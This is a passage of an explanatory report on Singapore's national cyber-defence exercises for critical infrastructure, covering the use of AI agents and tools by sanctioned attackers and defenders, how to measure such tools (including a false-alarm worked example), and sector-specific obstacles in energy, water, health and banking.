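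| 2024 | More than 200 | Seven testbeds, including the new rail and cloud ones | AI models ran on the cloud testbed |
| 2025 | More than 250 | Included 5G, power and rail | An AI tool suggested ways to attack |
| 2026 | Not published | A simulated computer network | Hundreds of AI agents attacked, and defenders had AI tools |

### All 11 sectors in 2025

The 2025 exercise was the first to include all 11 critical sectors. According to MINDEF's *AI-Enabled Capabilities and Collaboration with Industry Elevate Defence of Critical Infrastructure* (2025), 33 organisations took part alongside DIS and CSA, up from 26 the year before. The 2024 participants included no bank, hospital group or media company. The 2025 newcomers included Citibank, OCBC, UOB, the health group SingHealth, and the publisher and broadcaster that run most of Singapore's news outlets.

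The attackers came from six government bodies, two of which also oversee a critical sector: the Infocomm Media Development Authority for telecoms and the Land Transport Authority for transport. These regulators could therefore see how operators respond to an attack, which an annual audit would hardly show them. But an operator may be reluctant to try something risky, or to admit that it does not know what to do, in front of its regulator.

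The organisers used an AI tool to plan the attacks. It suggested attack paths, such as a route from a supplier's account through the office network to a railway's control system, and the planners chose and refined them. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the armed forces' cyber test centre, CyTEC, developed the tool. The planners also used intelligence from real cyber operations, according to SUTD's *Cyber-Defence Exercise Incorporates Real Combat Intelligence for Realistic Training* (2025), a university's summary of a newspaper report. Companies such as Google Cloud and Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, advised on the scenarios.

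A tool like this can save planners time and may suggest routes they would have missed. But people still carried out the attacks, so the defenders faced an opponent working at human speed.

### Hundreds of AI agents in 2026

The annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise in November 2026 included attacks by AI agents. *Annual Critical Infrastructure Defence Exercise features AI cyberthreats for the first time* (Kong, 2026), a report for the broadcaster CNA, described hundreds of agents that could take control of a simulated computer network within hours. The exercise also featured AI tools to help defenders prepare for attacks on essential services.

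The organisers do not appear to have published a list of participants, the scenarios, the AI models behind the agents or the results. It is therefore unclear whether the agents took over a network that people were defending, or had only shown beforehand that they could take over an undefended one. It is also unclear whether the defenders used AI during the attacks or only to train for them.

CIDeX's results could be valuable because the exercise put AI attackers and human defenders on the same network. The British AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range had no security staff, so it could not show whether people can stop the newest models. CIDeX's organisers may already know how long the defenders took to notice the AI agents and how often they shut them out. Because the network was simulated, the organisers could publish those figures without revealing a weakness in any real power station.

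The number of agents alone is a poor measure of the threat. A hundred agents that all try the same stolen password are barely more dangerous than one. But agents that split up the work, with some searching for flaws while others move through the network, could overwhelm a blue team that can investigate only a few alarms at a time.

### Was it really the first time?

Kong's claim that AI threats featured for the first time is true only in a narrow sense. MINDEF had already described AI's role in planning the 2025 attacks, though AI did not carry them out.

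The accounts of 2024 are harder to reconcile. Foo wrote in the armed forces' magazine that the cloud testbed included live "AI-driven threats", which sounds like AI attacking the defenders. If so, Kong's claim is wrong by two years. However, MINDEF said the testbed had live AI models that helped defenders understand the weaknesses of such models. A specialist who worked on the testbed told Foo that it let defenders "recognise AI-centric threats", which could refer to attacks by AI or to weaknesses in AI models.

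The ministry's version is more specific, so AI was probably something to protect in 2024, an aid for planning attacks in 2025 and an attacker in 2026. If so, the 2026 exercise was a real change, because defenders had to deal with the speed and number of AI agents, not just attacks that AI had helped design.

### Practising who calls whom

A national emergency requires more than skill at finding intruders. If an attack cuts the power to a telephone exchange and a hospital, the power company needs phones to coordinate repairs, the telecom operator needs electricity, and the hospital needs to know how long its generators must last. Someone also has to decide whose power to restore first.

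The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) practises this kind of coordination in Exercise Cyber Star. CSA says the sixth and largest edition, in 2025, had close to 500 participants from the agency, the Digital and Intelligence Service and the owners of critical information infrastructure in all 11 sectors. The exercise tested how well the country could coordinate a response to large attacks on that infrastructure. CSA published no findings, such as how long participants took to agree on a decision or which plans they had to change afterwards.

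Official speeches and reports mention it alongside CIDeX, but a sector could do well in one exercise and badly in the other. For example, a water company's analysts might find every intruder while its chief executive does not know whom to call in the government.

### Exercises and live trials

To find out whether an AI tool helps defenders, an authority can test it in an exercise or on a real network. An exercise is good for measuring how many attacks the tool detects, because the red team can record everything it does. On a real network, nobody knows how many intruders the tool missed. UNC3886, for example, used methods designed to leave as few traces as possible.

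A live trial is much better than an exercise for measuring false alarms, because real networks are full of strange but harmless behaviour. For example, an engineer might log in from a hotel at midnight, or an old server might send the same faulty message every ten seconds. An exercise network has little of this behaviour, so a tool can look far more accurate there than it will be in practice.

Suppose a tool flags 95% of malicious events and 0.1% of harmless ones. The table compares a small exercise with one day on a large real network.

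| | Exercise | Real network |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 200 | 2 |
| Harmless events | 1,800 | 1,000,000 |
| Malicious events flagged | 190 | 1.9 on average |
| False alarms | About 2 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | 0.2% |

The tool works equally well in both cases, but almost every alarm in the exercise is worth investigating, compared with only about one in 500 on the real network. Analysts who find nothing behind hundreds of alarms may stop looking carefully, which would make the tool's 95% detection rate of little use.

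People also behave differently in an exercise. The blue team knows an attack is coming, has trained for it and has no other work that week. Organisers can make the attacks harder if a team is coping easily, so a lower success rate than last year's does not necessarily mean defences have got worse.

An authority can combine the two methods by having authorised testers attack a real network without warning most of its staff. This shows whether the night shift notices an intruder among the usual false alarms. It works best for office systems, because few operators would let a tester interfere with physical equipment such as a chlorine pump. A testbed is usually the only safe place to try the last steps of an attack on that equipment.

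CIDeX would also be a good place to measure what AI tools add. The organisers could give the tools to half the blue teams on the first day and to the other half on the second, with the AI agents launching attacks of similar difficulty on both days. If teams consistently found intruders sooner on the day they had the tools, that would be fairly strong evidence that the tools help. Reporting only that the defenders won would not show whether the tools or the analysts' skill made the difference.

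### The government's own tools

Singapore's government promised in May to share AI security tools with CII owners. Asked by a member of parliament about AI tools for finding vulnerabilities and testing patches, MDDI said the shared tools include adapted commercial products as well as the government's own. It said the government was also increasingly using AI to monitor attack surfaces, the parts of an organisation's systems that an attacker can reach.

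A tool that tests patches could be particularly useful to owners, because many can get patches much faster than they can check them. It might install an update on a copy of a billing system, run a thousand typical transactions and report any that fail, so that people would have to examine only the failures.

MDDI did not say which sectors would get the tools first, what the pilots had found or how the government would decide whether a tool was ready. In October the government again promised defenders advanced tools, including AI, in its new national cybersecurity strategy (Ng, 2026, *Cyber strategy*).

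CyTEC has also been experimenting with AI agents for digital forensics, which uses evidence such as logs and disks to work out what an intruder did. MINDEF said the agents can search for anomalies and automate repetitive tasks, leaving specialists more time to hunt for intruders. Defenders in the UNC3886 case, who had to search whole networks for hidden programs, could have used such help. But if an agent wrongly reports a machine as clean, the intruder could remain inside. MINDEF has not published how much time the agents save or how often they make errors.

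The first phase of a larger military cyber range was due to open in 2026 with an upgraded CyTEC. It is meant to simulate real networks more closely and on a larger scale, and to help the armed forces work with CII owners and companies. An owner could, for instance, try an AI tool on a model of its own network before connecting it to the real one.

The armed forces are also setting up Sectoral Cyber Defence Teams of regular soldiers and reservists with expertise in a particular sector, to support CSA. A reservist who maintains power stations for a living will understand their controllers better than most soldiers, but in a national emergency the stations' operator will also want that person at work.

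### Energy

The energy sector has taken part in CIDeX since the first edition. In 2025 the sector's participants were the Energy Market Authority, which regulates it, and six companies, including SP Group, which runs the power grid. MINDEF said the attackers tried to disrupt the power supply, but it did not say whether they succeeded or how any of the companies performed.

A tool that did well on the power testbed might still not suit a real power station. Old controllers often have too little memory to run security software, and some stop working if a scanner sends them unexpected messages. An AI agent that probed these controllers the way it probes a bank's servers could cause an outage. It is safer to copy the traffic between the controllers and have the tool analyse the copy, so that it can raise an alarm but cannot affect the equipment.

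Safety certification is another obstacle. A gas pipeline may have a separate safety controller that closes a valve if the pressure gets too high. Before the controller goes into service, assessors check that its exact combination of hardware, software and settings works reliably. If an AI tool changes the software, even to remove a flaw, that assessment may no longer apply. The tool can still recommend a change, but engineers may need weeks to show that the valve will close as it should.

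Energy companies have one advantage over banks in that their industrial networks are much more regular than office networks. A controller may exchange the same few messages with the same few machines for years, so a new connection stands out. A fairly simple tool, possibly one without frontier AI, could therefore detect some intrusions with few false alarms.

### Water

PUB, Singapore's national water agency, took part in both the 2024 and 2025 exercises. The published accounts do not include its team's results. Since 2022, the testbed has shown participants what an attack on a treatment plant might look like. But PUB is an unusual water utility because it supplies a whole country and can call on national defenders.

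A small-town utility could not easily copy its methods, even if the software were free. If a tool raises 20 alarms a night and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes five hours. A utility with one IT employee, who works only during the day, will either ignore the alarms or switch the tool off. A trial at a large utility with its own security staff would not reveal this problem.

If several small utilities shared a monitoring centre, its staff would still have to know the plants well enough to tell an attack from a routine repair, and someone would still have to drive out to switch a pump to manual control. A useful trial for this sector would therefore test the staff and the call-out arrangements as well as the tool.

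Water companies often have more time to respond to a problem than banks or telecom operators, because tanks and reservoirs hold a reserve and water can take hours to reach customers. An AI tool that spots a wrong chlorine dose after ten minutes may be good enough if operators can stop the water before it leaves the plant. In a bank, an attacker could make thousands of payments in that time.

### Health

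The health sector did not join CIDeX until 2025, when SingHealth was the only hospital group among the 33 organisations. MINDEF did not mention a hospital testbed in its 2025 account, and the seven testbeds of 2024 did not include one. SingHealth's team may have gained useful practice in defending an office network, but the published scenarios would not have shown how an attack affects a hospital ward.

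Patient care limits how far a hospital can let an AI tool act alone. If the tool disconnects a suspicious monitor in intensive care, nurses might miss a falling heart rate. A hospital could let the tool isolate office computers automatically but require a clinician's approval for anything connected to a patient. The tool would then respond more slowly where an attack could do the most harm.

Hospitals also cannot patch much of their equipment themselves. The manufacturer of a scanner or an infusion pump usually has to approve an update, so when a tool finds a flaw in one, the hospital may still have to wait for an approved update to fix it.

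Patient privacy is a further difficulty, because security logs can contain patients' names or show that a particular person visited a cancer clinic. If the AI model runs on a supplier's computers abroad, the hospital may have to remove such details before it sends the logs. This protects patients but may also remove a clue, such as one account having opened 4,000 records of people never treated at that hospital. Running a downloadable model on the hospital's own machines would avoid the problem, if the hospital can afford the machines and someone to maintain them.

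A hospital would need to know how often the tool interrupted care, which a trial in a bank would not normally measure, as well as how many attacks it found. A realistic trial would also include at least one supplier, because the attack on the pathology company Synnovis, which delayed thousands of appointments in Britain, showed that a supplier can matter as much as the hospital itself.

### Banking

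Banks are the easiest place to try AI security tools because the large ones have thousands of similar servers, their own security teams and spare systems for testing updates. In Singapore, the financial taskforce that MAS and ABS announced in July also plans proof-of-concept trials of such tools.

More than four months later, neither organisation appears to have published any results. They have not named the tools, said which banks are testing them or explained what would count as success. The trials may still be under way. Hong Kong's testing framework for banks covers response and recovery and is not a trial of AI tools.

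OCBC and UOB are in both the taskforce and CIDeX. DBS, the third big local bank on the taskforce, was not listed as a participant in the 2025 exercise. Citibank took part in the exercise but is not a named member of the taskforce. A tool that passes the taskforce's trials could go on to CIDeX, where the red team could attack it on a network the bank did not build.

Results from banks are also a misleading guide to other sectors because banks are so well equipped. A tool that halves the time DBS takes to investigate an alarm would not help a small broker with no security analysts. Bank secrecy makes the evidence harder to share, since the records of an attack may include customers' accounts and payments.

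MAS could publish combined figures without naming a bank or revealing a weakness: how many tools the taskforce tried, what share of planted attacks the tools found, how many false alarms they raised per day and how many staff hours they saved or added. Even a negative result would help. If three banks found that a popular tool produced too many false alarms to be usable, a hospital with a much smaller security team would know not to buy it.
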